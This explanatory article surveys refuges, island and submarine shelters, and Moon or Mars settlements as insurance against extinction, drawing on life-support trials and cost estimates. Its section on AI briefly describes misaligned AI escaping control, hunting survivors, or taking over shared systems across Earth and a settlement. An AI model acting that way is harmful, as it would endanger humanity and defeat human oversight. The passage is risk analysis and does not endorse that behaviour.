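# Refuges and off-world settlements built with AI and robots as insurance against human extinction

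## What is a refuge or settlement supposed to insure against?

A refuge is a protected place on Earth meant to keep a group of people alive through a worldwide disaster so that they can rebuild afterwards. A settlement is a place beyond Earth where people live permanently and have children, unlike a base with rotating crews such as the International Space Station. For about two decades, a small number of economists, philosophers and risk researchers have proposed one or the other as insurance against human extinction, and Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has made the case for a second planet widely known. Unlike most insurance, a refuge or settlement does nothing for most of the people the disaster strikes and benefits only the few who happen to be inside and their descendants.

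Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, classes refuges and settlements as "Plan B". Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, and Plan C is to leave records for some later civilisation to find. Turchin wants work on all three at the same time, but he thinks prevention is simpler and more likely to succeed.

### Why the last few thousand people matter

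A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, sets a fairly low threshold of at least 10 million deaths on at least two continents, which would include the 1918 influenza. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* lists permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as examples. A backup population could protect against extinction and perhaps collapse, but it would do little against a permanent tyranny. That is partly why Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, leaves totalitarian regimes out of his analysis.

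A catastrophe that killed all but 8,000 of eight billion people would have a death toll only one part in a million lower than extinction. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) describes a backup of about that size, in which "a few thousand humans survive" in a sealed habitat while everyone else dies. Because such a habitat would barely reduce the death toll, the case for paying for it rests on the people who would live later.

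*How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny, quotes a 1983 calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. On those assumptions, some 500 trillion people are still to come, and extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. The result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If it lasts only ten thousand more years, the number of future people falls to 500 billion, which is still about a thousand times the death toll of that war.

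Jebari notes that some philosophers give weight only to actual people, not to people who may never exist, and calls this a minority view. For anyone who holds it, a refuge is an expensive way to save a handful of lives. Beckstead concedes that the cost per life saved would probably be high, and says the attraction is a low cost per "future generation allowed to exist". Jebari replies that we do not know which moral theory is right, so a theory that counts future people deserves some weight, and the number of future people is so large that some weight is enough. That argument will not persuade a reader who distrusts letting enormous numbers settle a question of principle.

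Even if future people do count, a refuge makes a difference only when a disaster would otherwise leave too few survivors. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the value of preparing for such disasters depends on how much people differ in vulnerability. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster leaves either a great many people alive or nobody, and preparing for the borderline cases is pointless. If some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live far away or have stores, the number of survivors falls gradually toward zero as disasters become more severe. Hanson wrote this as 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where T is the population, S the severity of the disaster and D the number who die. For a small disaster, D is almost equal to S. For a huge one, roughly T²/S people survive.

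In that world, humanity could end up just above or just below the number of survivors it needs to avoid extinction, and a refuge could decide which. Hanson assumed that number was 100 people living close together. If deaths in disasters follow the curve that fits deaths in past wars, halving the number needed would cut the rate of events that cause extinction by about a quarter. Hanson calls the analysis "very crude", and the data contain no event near extinction, so the far end of the curve is a guess.

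### What a backup has to do

To work as insurance, a refuge or settlement must exist before the catastrophe, escape it, last without imports, and then rebuild. Researchers combine these requirements into a single number called conditional survival, which is the probability that the refuge or settlement keeps humanity going if everyone else dies. Multiplying this number by the probability of the catastrophe gives the reduction in extinction risk.

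Timing matters more than enthusiasts tend to allow. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes purely for illustration a 1 per cent chance per century of losing the Earth's population and a colony with 90 per cent conditional survival. A colony that is ready today removes 0.90 percentage points of risk over the century. One that needs thirty years to become independent removes 0.63, and one that its builders finish after the catastrophe removes nothing. Jebari adds that a refuge needs people in it beforehand. Someone who runs for shelter during an epidemic may already carry the germ, so he wants a permanent population whose members change every year or so and pass through quarantine on the way in. (The quarantine would have to outlast the incubation period, which for an engineered germ nobody knows in advance.)

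Escaping the catastrophe means avoiding correlated failure, where one cause destroys both the Earth's population and the backup. Jebari borrows a principle from safety engineering, which is to use several barriers that are each sufficient alone, independent of one another and as different in kind as possible. Distance is one such barrier and a kilometre of rock is another, but neither works against everything. Turyshev lists causes that could reach both the Earth and the backup, including shared pathogens, shared software, shared command systems, war and astronomical events. Distance would protect a colony on Mars from an asteroid that hits the Earth, but it would protect the colony less well from a faulty program that runs on both planets.

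Most of the engineering work is in making a refuge or settlement last without imports. A self-sufficient place can replace its people, supplies and equipment indefinitely with no imports. Interruption endurance is a less demanding property, the length of time a place can survive after deliveries stop. For any one supply, endurance equals the stock above the minimum residents must keep, divided by the rate at which use exceeds local production.

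The 1,000 residents of Turyshev's reference settlement eat 226 tonnes of dry food a year, or 0.62 tonnes a day, and hold 112 tonnes in reserve. If they grow nothing and can eat the entire reserve, it lasts 180 days. If they grow half their food, it lasts almost a year, and if they grow nine tenths, it lasts nearly five years. If they grow all of it, food is no longer the limit. The settlement as a whole can last only until the first essential runs out, and that may well be a drug or a pump seal.

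Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that an industry or life-support system can make or recycle. A settlement with high closure can still depend on imports. Turyshev models a settlement of 1,000 people with a factory that makes all 100 tonnes of one family of products they need each year. The factory still requires 16.1 tonnes a year of imported inputs and support. The residents also wear out about 1,510 tonnes of equipment a year, nearly seven times the weight of the food they eat, and making more steel locally can't make up for a missing sensor.

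A refuge on Earth has an easier task than a settlement in this respect, because it has to last only until the surface is habitable again. Jebari calls his refuges self-sufficient, but he describes long interruption endurance: provisions for a few decades, some food grown indoors, and a small reactor that runs for 30 years without refuelling. Such a refuge would struggle in one of his own examples, a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radioactivity. He estimates that it would leave lethal contamination for about 60 years, twice the life of the reactor core. Settlers on Mars would have to support themselves indefinitely unless they had kept the means to fly home.

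Hanson and Jebari disagree about how survivors should rebuild. Hanson holds that a society's productivity depends on its scale, so 100 people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming. Their machines would soon break down, and their books would describe things they could not use. He would therefore put real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in the refuge, with the tools they know, and leave their descendants to redevelop industry. At past rates of growth they would be back at today's level within 20,000 years, which he regards as a trivial delay on a cosmic scale. Jebari would send people out with solar cells, hydroponic equipment, small-scale manufacturing plants and a library of science, because the easily mined coal and oil are largely gone and because a small, exposed population is in danger for as long as it stays small. His concern about rebuilding slowly seems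 right, but he does not explain who would repair the solar cells. Hanson's approach would not work off the Earth. Nobody can hunt and gather on Mars, so a settlement there has to keep an industrial society running from the first day.

### From bunkers to a second planet

During the Cold War, governments built bunkers for officials, and Switzerland built them for nearly everyone, but these were meant to preserve a state or its citizens through a nuclear war. Hanson asked what it would take to preserve the species, in a chapter that circulated as a draft in August 2007 and appeared the next year in a book on global catastrophic risks. He pictured well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and bar the door. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, mainly examined the cost-effectiveness of stopping asteroids, but he also took up Hanson's suggestion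 and wrote that he knew of no refuge on Earth that was remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied.

Soon afterwards, Matheny put more emphasis on space in a paper with Ćirković and Sandberg. They argued that colonising space early is perhaps the most effective protection, because a species' chance of survival is closely tied to the extent of its range, though refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper. Jebari also stressed cost in 2014, and suspected a "science fiction bias" among people who propose the Moon first. He proposed instead a set of underground refuges of about 150 people each, near the number with whom one person can keep up stable relationships, with residents chosen by a lottery resembling jury duty. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) examined the design criteria a refuge would have to meet in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, while Beckstead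 doubted that many catastrophes are severe enough to require a refuge and mild enough for it to survive.

Musk argues that a single sufficiently bad event could end humanity while it lives on one planet, and that a self-sufficient settlement on a second planet would remove this weakness. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) quotes him on the "strong humanitarian argument for making life multiplanetary", alongside similar statements by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the former NASA administrator Michael Griffin, but concludes that spreading into space could make annihilation more likely. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) summarises Musk's view as being that an autonomous colony on Mars would be an insurance policy for civilisation. This autonomy matters because, as Turyshev points out, a colony that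 still needs controllers, medicines or fuel from Earth can have low conditional survival however many people live in it.

The proposals now come in several kinds:

- An underground bunker relies on rock, sealed doors and stored supplies.
- An island uses the sea as its barrier, and Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, examine existing islands for the purpose.
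- An ocean habitat, in most versions a converted nuclear submarine, stays underwater with its own power and air.
- An orbital habitat circles in free space and can rotate to imitate gravity.
- A Moon settlement would be close enough to Earth for regular supply, with regolith, the loose dust and broken rock of the surface, as its shielding.
- A Mars settlement would be much harder to reach or rescue but would have a thin atmosphere and water-bearing minerals to draw on.
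- An archive preserves seeds, genomes or knowledge without any people.
- A store of frozen embryos would preserve potential people, if someone or something could raise them.

### AI as workforce and as threat

Hanson's hundred survivors cannot run an industrial society because they are too few to practise all its trades. AI systems and robots might do the missing work, which could give a small group the skills of a large one. They might also do the construction. "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up," Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, says in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026).

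A small group lacks spare parts as well as skill. Turyshev works through a repair that takes 18 hours: eight for diagnosis, four for queueing, four for exchanging the part and two for testing. An AI that cuts diagnosis to one hour shortens the repair to 11 hours. If the spare part takes 30 days to arrive, the same AI shortens the repair from 738 hours to 731.

AI may also cause the catastrophe if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Миронов, 2026) reports an interview in which Musk named loss of control over AI, natural disaster and world war among the dangers that justify archives on the Moon and Mars. Beckstead put runaway AI among his "overkill" cases, in which a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Being underground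 or far away protects people from blast, fallout and germs, but a hostile AI could seek them out.

A settlement that depends on AI for labour may also be exposed to the dangers of AI. If its machines run the same systems as those on Earth, a fault or hostile takeover could disable the machines in both places at once. Turyshev therefore calls for control systems of different designs, and for safe states enforced by an independent mechanism.

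## How well could bunkers, islands and ocean habitats on Earth work?

Baum and colleagues think the ideal refuge would have no contact with the Earth's surface, a property they call surface-independence. An underground or underwater refuge could achieve this by making its own air, power and food, and neither the catastrophe nor desperate people outside could then easily reach the residents. Nuclear submarines come closest today, but Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), give the longest known dive as only three months. An island can feed people for centuries, but germs, fallout and strangers can all reach it. Most designs trade off isolation against endurance.

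### Underground shelters

Switzerland has gone furthest in building shelters. Beckstead cites figures of 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for the whole population plus a million more people, and food and basic fuel for four and a half months. Private firms advertise shelters for longer stays, though the durations are the firms' own claims. Radius Engineering, an American company that had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, advertises models that protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Vivos, another American firm, planned shelters for 1,000 people each, with a year's food.

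People would have to reach such shelters after the alarm, and Beckstead notes that a missile attack might not leave them enough time. Mount Weather, a US government bunker, was at first all-male, so its occupants could have preserved a chain of command but could not have sustained a population.

Storing ten years' food for a refuge is feasible, although vitamins and fats deteriorate in storage. *Chemical synthesis of food from CO2 for space missions and food resilience* (García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues, 2021) equates an astronaut's ration of 2,800 kilocalories a day to about 0.70 kilograms of dry carbohydrate. At that rate, the 150 people in Jebari's proposed refuge would eat 38 tonnes a year, or less than 400 tonnes in ten years. A real diet would weigh more.

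Residents staying for several decades would have to make their food inside. Baum and colleagues note that growing plants would also freshen the air, but they consider chemical synthesis more energy-efficient, though the food would be less pleasant to eat. García Martínez and colleagues describe a process that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into formic acid and then formaldehyde, which further reactions build up into sugars or glycerol, a sweet syrup already added to food. They expect 10 to 21 per cent of the electricity to end up as food energy, so one person's food would take 15 to 33 kilowatt-hours a day. Food for 150 people would need a constant 100 to 200 kilowatts, which a small reactor could supply.

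In 2021, García Martínez and colleagues knew of no pilot plant that had made digestible food from carbon dioxide without living organisms, although the firm Air Company claimed to have done it. Glycerol is safe in doses that supply about half of an astronaut's calories, and perhaps in larger doses, but people can't live on it alone. The researchers found that bacteria that feed on hydrogen did better in the same comparison, and they recommend the bacteria over their own chemical method.

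Nearly all the electricity used in a bunker becomes heat, which rock carries away slowly. Baum and colleagues suggest spreading the heat through networks of pipes, or building next to running groundwater or in ice. Rock warms by about 25°C per kilometre of depth, so deeper bunkers are harder to cool. Turchin and Green conclude that a sealed bunker more than about a kilometre down would be extremely difficult. For a bunker with a reactor and a decade of stores, removing heat is probably harder than feeding the residents.

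*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an inflatable plastic room that doesn't need to be underground. It is meant to protect people from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which might multiply unchecked because nothing preys on them. Air enters through several filters in a row and keeps the room at a slightly higher pressure than its surroundings, so any leak flows outward. The room has to stand inside a garage or barn because a gust of wind could overcome the pressure.

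The author generously estimates that four people would breathe 100,000 cubic metres of air in a year. The dustiest air on record holds about ten million microbes per cubic metre, so that much air could carry a trillion microbes. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1 per cent, the filters could pass no more than one in 100 trillion. The best evidence on filter performance comes from Cold War plants that handled plutonium dust. Tests at Los Alamos found that filters in series passed one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. On the author's assumptions, about one microbe a year would get through at the average rate and about a hundred at the worst. One more filter might close the gap, as the author expects, but this needs testing.

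The materials would cost $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 per person, excluding labour and the building around the room. The author hopes that governments would protect utility workers so that the grid stays on, and suggests solar panels, batteries and a propane generator in case they do not. The author still lists moving the plans "from paper to reality" as future work, though a company now exists to sell the shelters.

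The inflatable room grew out of a more ambitious plan. People had discussed "civilizational" refuges on the same forum since 2014, and activity picked up around 2021, possibly because money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX seemed to be available. Some earlier designs were expensive fortified structures, which the author would not go back to even with much more money.

### Islands

Islands have the best record against disease. Turchin and Green note in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that quarantine spared New Caledonia and American Samoa any deaths from the 1918 influenza. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams studied the first two years of COVID-19 and counted both Western Australia and China as successful refuges, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). China's success suggests that a refuge doesn't have to be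 remote if it can control who enters. But most of the world's factories and ships kept working during COVID-19, so neither place had to manage without imports.

For more severe disasters, Turchin and Green want an island several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, with 100 to 1,000 residents and no airport. It should have fertile ground, its own energy, a harbour, and a mountain at least a kilometre high to protect against tsunamis. They chose 15 islands from roughly a million. Their favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, where about 45 people live at a research station. The round trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. The main island has 3,000 sheep, fresh water from its ice cap, and perhaps geothermal heat.

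The island has no large trees, so the survivors' descendants could live there for centuries without being able to build a ship. Turchin and Green therefore propose stocking tree seeds and shelter for the seedlings. The island's current staff is also smaller than the minimum population they set for a refuge.

Turchin and Green also consider Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where six people at a time run a simulated Mars base for part of the year. The base cannot grow its own food. They reason that if people cannot make a settlement there self-sustaining, they certainly cannot do it on Mars.

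A large island could preserve much more than a few families. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could keep roughly mid-twentieth-century technology and that its people could repopulate the Earth within several centuries. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) examined how island countries would fare if soot or volcanic haze blocked the sunlight. They found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to be the most resilient. The University of Otago (2023) led its announcement with the finding that New Zealand was among the few island nations that could continue to feed themselves.

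The economy looks weaker outside food production. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand would struggle with little or no trade, that parts of its energy supply are precarious, and that it cannot make some essential components. They warn that failures in these areas could quickly cause society to break down. The food result also has conditions. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that the frost-resistant crops New Zealand grows now could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. Both findings can be true because farmers could also raise animals on hardy grass or grow tender crops in greenhouses. But all of this requires farms, fuel and transport to keep working after the country has lost its suppliers.

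Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics, cyberattacks and power grid failures, and concluded that no place on Earth is resilient to all these threats. Australia does best across the range, but it would still need to keep trading. The researchers based their country results partly on how often the literature names a country or describes one like it, so they call these results illustrative and do not offer a ranking. They also found that the qualities that make a place resilient often conflict.

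An island refuge also needs to close its borders quickly, because a disease may reach a country with millions of people and busy airports before anyone orders a quarantine. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) left open how fast each country could close its borders, and whether Tasmania, Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island would be a better choice than a whole nation.

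### Submarines, undersea habitats and floating ones

Turchin and Green have worked out the nuclear submarine in more detail than any other ocean design. Its reactor runs for 15 to 20 years without refuelling and provides the power to make fresh water from seawater and split water for oxygen. The sea carries away waste heat, which would be a problem in a bunker. Their example, the American Ohio class, has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each. Removing the missiles would free 1,416 tonnes, enough for five years of food and other supplies at 5 kilograms per person per day.

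Five years is also about the longest Turchin and Green think a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. Seawater corrodes the hull, barnacles grow on it, and machinery breaks. Submarines also typically remove carbon dioxide from the air with chemicals that get used up. The five-year figure is therefore a calculation that depends on several things going right, while crews have demonstrated three months. A refuge submarine would have some advantages over a warship on patrol, since it could stay still near its port and could surface after many kinds of catastrophe.

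The costs depend on how much of the submarine already exists:

- For $1 million to $100 million, navies could give submarines already in service a second mission by adding seeds, tools, books and more women to the crews.
- Converting a retired submarine would cost $100 million to $1 billion and house 100 to 300 people.
- A purpose-built submarine for 200 to 500 people, with a titanium hull and a second reactor, would cost $2 billion.
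- A fleet of about ten such submarines would cost $100 billion.

Turchin and Green call these estimates preliminary, and the $2 billion looks far too low. They quote $6 billion for one of the American navy's newest missile submarines, without the extra equipment. The cheap upgrade is the most attractive option on their figures, because they guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment and some of their crews would escape almost any sudden disaster. Those crews are still overwhelmingly male. The American navy had selected only 50 women for its Ohio-class submarines by 2016.

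Fixed undersea habitats are much less developed. Marine Technology News' *DEEP Installs Pilot Subsea Habitat in Florida Keys* (2026) reports that the ocean engineering firm DEEP has installed a habitat called Vanguard on the seabed, 17 metres down, after 18 months of design, building and testing. It holds up to four people on missions of five days or more, with a support buoy floating nearby. At the start of July 2026, DEEP was still testing it and had not yet sent down a research crew. Marine Technology News' *Unique Group Provides Subsea Engineering for Open-Ocean Human Habitat* (2026) gives the structure a 20-year design life and calls it the first open-ocean habitat deployed in American waters for more than 40 years. It is the second undersea habitat in the Keys, according to Harris's *Take a look at this new private undersea habitat* (2026).

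Vanguard is designed for marine research, and its crews will depend on support from the surface. The 20-year figure is how long the structure should last, not how long people could stay in it. It does show that a private firm can install a small habitat quickly, which is a step towards a refuge. A larger habitat might serve as a store and dormitory for a submarine, an idea Turchin and Green take from the writer David Brin. The submarine would supply power and transport, and the moored underwater base would provide room for more people and for farming.

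Floating settlements would be out of reach of looters on land, but they would depend on the same air and sunlight as everyone else, and any passing ship could bring infection. Turchin and Green mention them only briefly, as a possible forerunner of a giant submarine "Ark" that would carry 2,000 to 5,000 people for 10 to 100 years. They put the Ark's cost at $20 billion in one place and up to $100 billion in another. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the two differ so much and the Ark would be perhaps 20 times the size of the largest submarine ever built.

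### Would a refuge change the outcome?

Even a refuge that worked perfectly might make no difference. In Beckstead's analysis, a refuge matters only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He leaves aside how likely the catastrophes are and asks which of them would meet the other two conditions.

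Some people already have protection, including those in bunkers and submarines and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples who live without modern technology and meet few outsiders. A new refuge adds something only if the catastrophe reaches all of them. The isolated peoples weaken the case for new refuges more than the existing shelters do, because most shelters hold food for a year or less and would be useless in a longer emergency.

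Next he sorts the catastrophes by size. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too small to threaten extinction. Nuclear war is far larger, but a 1979 American government report estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians in the first 30 days, far short of extinction. Nobody in a bunker would survive a physics experiment that destroyed the planet, and a bunker would not protect people from environmental damage that outlasted its supplies.

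War, an eruption or an asteroid could also cause a worldwide famine. A refuge would hold far less food than remained outside in grain, livestock and fish. Its advantage would be that hungry people could not reach its stores, but an armed group that seized a grain elevator could also keep them out.

This leaves two cases where a refuge might hold the only survivors, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb. Beckstead doubts both. The pandemic would have to reach the isolated peoples, perhaps through animals or by someone spraying the pathogen from the air. Nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and its fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone.

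If a catastrophe leaves survivors elsewhere, the refuge has to help them rebuild. Beckstead thinks a collapse of the modern order would very probably spare more than one person in 10,000, or over 800,000 people today. They would inherit most of the world's houses, mines and farms, and many would know how to farm or hunt. A few hundred people in a refuge would add little to the survivors' numbers or supplies, but they might be the only group that has food, tools and skills in one place and is used to working together. Beckstead considers this one of the best arguments for refuges, though he would still rather spend the money on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production.

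Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) found an earlier version of this case persuasive. That adds little independent support, because Open Philanthropy had paid for Beckstead's research and then hired him.

Jebari answers that the disaster most likely to wipe out humanity may be one nobody has listed, and that a general barrier protects against unknown dangers as well as known ones. Beckstead replies that an unforeseen catastrophe would probably also be too small or too large for a refuge to help, or a matter of food and social order. Neither can prove the point. Turchin and Green report that Jebari made a different argument at a 2017 workshop, that refuges would matter even with many survivors elsewhere because they would pass on culture and give people a place to regroup. This accepts much of what Beckstead says about extinction and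 builds on the possibility he left open. Turchin and Green add that without such places, survivors could spend generations looting and lose the skills they need to rebuild, because scavenging from a dead civilisation is easier than making things.

Turchin and Green also dispute that refuges would help in only a narrow range of catastrophes. They use asteroids as a rough guide. Bodies 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than bodies 1 kilometre across, and bodies 100 kilometres across are another 30 times rarer. If submarines matter only for the middle size, about 97 per cent of these impacts are too small to threaten extinction, 3 per cent are the right size, and 0.1 per cent are too large for a refuge to help. A refuge would therefore help in about 30 out of 31 impacts big enough to threaten extinction.

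The calculation assumes that a 10-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone outside the refuge or leave survivors who could not recover, and Beckstead questions this. It also works only for hazards whose large events are much rarer than their small ones. That pattern does not apply to a germ designed to kill everyone. Turchin and Green also accept that a submarine could never withstand a hostile superintelligence.

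In their better reply, they expect synthetic biology to make an artificial pandemic much more likely within about 20 years, and they suggest that someone could release many different pathogens at once. If they are right, pandemics, which Beckstead considered the least implausible case for a refuge, become the main reason to build one.

### What automation would add

Keeping a refuge occupied and in working order for decades is expensive and dull, and the disaster it is meant for may never happen. Robots could inspect pumps, change filters and rotate supplies, which would keep the refuge ready at all times and give each crew less to do. A crew would still have to live there, because people who arrive after an outbreak starts may bring the disease with them, as Jebari warned.

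Turchin and Green suggest equipping a submarine with printers that make metal parts and remote-controlled drones that repair the hull. They think the drones might extend the five-year limit somewhat. They also imagine that, probably after 2050, robots could build the refuge and partly reproduce themselves, while AI runs it and guides the recovery. They cite no working example of a refuge that machines maintain.

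Smaller crews would make supplies last longer. If 50 people could run the converted Ohio, the same 1,416 tonnes would last them more than 15 years, and the hull would wear out well before the food ran out. But ecologists commonly give 50 as the minimum population for avoiding inbreeding in the short term, and the purpose of a refuge is to protect people. It would make more sense to keep all 155 places and give the ones that automation frees to farmers, doctors and teachers.

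## Can people live and raise children in a sealed habitat?

Settlers on the Moon or Mars would have to reuse the same air and water for as long as their habitat lasted, and their children would have to grow up inside it. By contrast, the crew of a refuge submarine can surface for air after many kinds of catastrophe, and people in a bunker can filter air from outside.

### Air, water, food, waste and heat

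Engineers treat life support as a set of stocks, such as the oxygen in the air or the water in a tank, and the flows that fill and drain them. Turyshev writes the balance for each material as dS/dt = P + I − L − C, where S is the usable stock, P is local production, I is imports, L is what recycling fails to recover, and C is the amount that growth makes unavailable, such as the air that fills a new building.

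In his reference case, an adult uses 0.84 kilograms of oxygen and 4 kilograms of water a day, and breathes out 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide. A thousand residents therefore send 4 tonnes of water a day through the recycling plant. If the plant recovers 98 per cent, they lose 29.2 tonnes a year, and a 200-tonne reserve lasts about seven years. At 99.9 per cent, they lose 1.46 tonnes a year, and the same reserve lasts 137 years. If they could also extract 20 tonnes a year from local ice or minerals, 98.63 per cent recovery would be enough to keep their stock steady.

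Equipment on the International Space Station has recovered about 98 per cent of the water it collects, but it collects only urine and moisture from the air. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023) estimates that urine and moisture would make up about 20 per cent of the wastewater a long mission could produce, since people would also wash themselves and their clothes. *Water Management Considerations for a Self-Sustaining Moonbase* (2024) gives a recovery rate of 90 to 97 per cent for the main stage of treatment. At higher rates, mineral scale and microbial films build up in the equipment. Brine dryers can recover more, but they need more energy per litre and more consumables.

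The plant will also break down. Suppose it stops for ten days in every 35. It then has 25 days to treat 35 days' wastewater, so it needs a capacity of at least 1.4 times the normal inflow. At 1.25 times, the backlog grows by 15 tonnes each cycle, and a tank of any size eventually overflows. At 1.5 times, the plant clears the backlog five days before the next stoppage.

Failures in the air system leave less time for repairs. If air recycling stopped in a habitat of 100,000 cubic metres, 1,000 people would raise carbon dioxide tenfold by breathing, from 0.04 to 0.40 kilopascals, in about 16 hours. Oxygen would take nearly five days to fall by 3 kilopascals, about a seventh of its normal pressure. A hole of 100 square centimetres in a 1,000-cubic-metre compartment would let out a fifth of the air in two to three minutes. Contaminants can also build up in water that is recycled efficiently. If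 a pipe or seal sheds one milligram a day of a contaminant that recycling doesn't remove into 10 cubic metres of water, the level reaches 10 micrograms per litre in 100 days, even if no water is lost.

Growing food takes the most power. Turyshev allows 50 square metres of crops per person, under lamps that draw an average of 6.7 megawatts for 1,000 people. Less than 2 per cent of that electricity ends up as food energy. The plants would give off about 225 tonnes of water vapour a day, more than fifty times what the residents use, so if recycling lost 1 per cent of it, the settlement would lose 821 tonnes of water a year. As in a bunker, the power ends up as heat, but the settlement would need radiators to release it to a cold sky. Including the heat from a reactor and factories, it would need about nine hectares of radiator surface in the warmer of Turyshev's two Mars cases.

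### What the closed trials found

According to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, the Soviet Union began the first large trials of life support systems that use living organisms to supply air, water and food, and the United States, Japan and Europe followed. The Soviet facility BIOS-3, completed in 1972, was an underground steel chamber in Siberia with room for three people. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) reports that it regenerated over 90 per cent of its air and water while sealed for periods of four and six months. It produced about half of the crew's food.

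Nelson and his co-authors worked for the company that ran Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse of 1.28 hectares in Arizona. Eight people entered in September 1991 to live for two years among rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh, a small ocean and about 2,000 square metres of crops. The building leaked less than 10 per cent of its air a year, whereas earlier facilities had leaked 1 to 10 per cent a day.

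Biosphere 2's air contained about 100 kilograms of carbon and its soil about 540,000, so a small change in the soil or plants had a large effect on the air. Carbon dioxide averaged 1,060 parts per million in June and 2,466 in December, when short days slowed photosynthesis. The designers had expected such swings and installed a machine that turned carbon dioxide into limestone. But oxygen also fell unexpectedly, from 20.9 to 16.0 per cent in under a year, which is like moving to an altitude of 3,300 metres. Limestone production accounted for only 0.9 percentage points of the fall. Turyshev attributes the rest to microbes and the chemistry of the building. At the old leak rates, outside air would have seeped in and hidden much of the oxygen loss.

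Biosphere 2 also needed an average of 700 kilowatts of electricity, or almost 90 per resident, in addition to sunlight, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. Turyshev allows 11.8 kilowatts per resident for everything except manufacturing. Biosphere 2 is an extreme comparison because it was a glasshouse in a desert, but Turyshev's figure depends on assumptions about equipment that nobody has run at that scale.

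China has since got better results from a much smaller system. Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has 500 cubic metres of space and 120 square metres of crops on three tiers. Eight volunteers aged 24 to 30 took turns living there in groups of four for 370 days, and the longest unbroken stay was 200 days. They grew 35 kinds of plants and raised mealworms on crop waste. The system recycled all its oxygen and water, and the researchers calculated an overall closure of 98.2 per cent, but it supplied only 73 per cent of the food by dry weight. The overall figure is higher because water makes up most of the mass that people use.

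A change of crew upset the balance between people and plants. The second group breathed out about 10 per cent more carbon dioxide than the first, and after they moved in, the level passed 3,000 parts per million. This slowed the plants, which then absorbed less. The operators restored the balance by adjusting the hours of light and the rate at which waste fermented. In an earlier 105-day trial, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, 69 square metres of crops could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men, but could absorb it from one man and two women. Diet was a weak point in another Chinese trial, of 180 days. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* records that daily intake fell from about 2,600 kilocalories in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth.

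A few healthy adults can therefore live for months on recycled air and water. None of these trials tested whether residents could replace worn-out pumps and lamps without outside factories, and none included a child.

### Radiation

Mars has no global magnetic field and very little air to stop cosmic rays. Measurements by the Curiosity rover imply a surface dose of about 232 millisieverts a year, a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to living tissue. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career. An unshielded settler would pass 600 on the rover's measure in under three years, though Turyshev warns against comparing the two figures directly because they use different dose measures.

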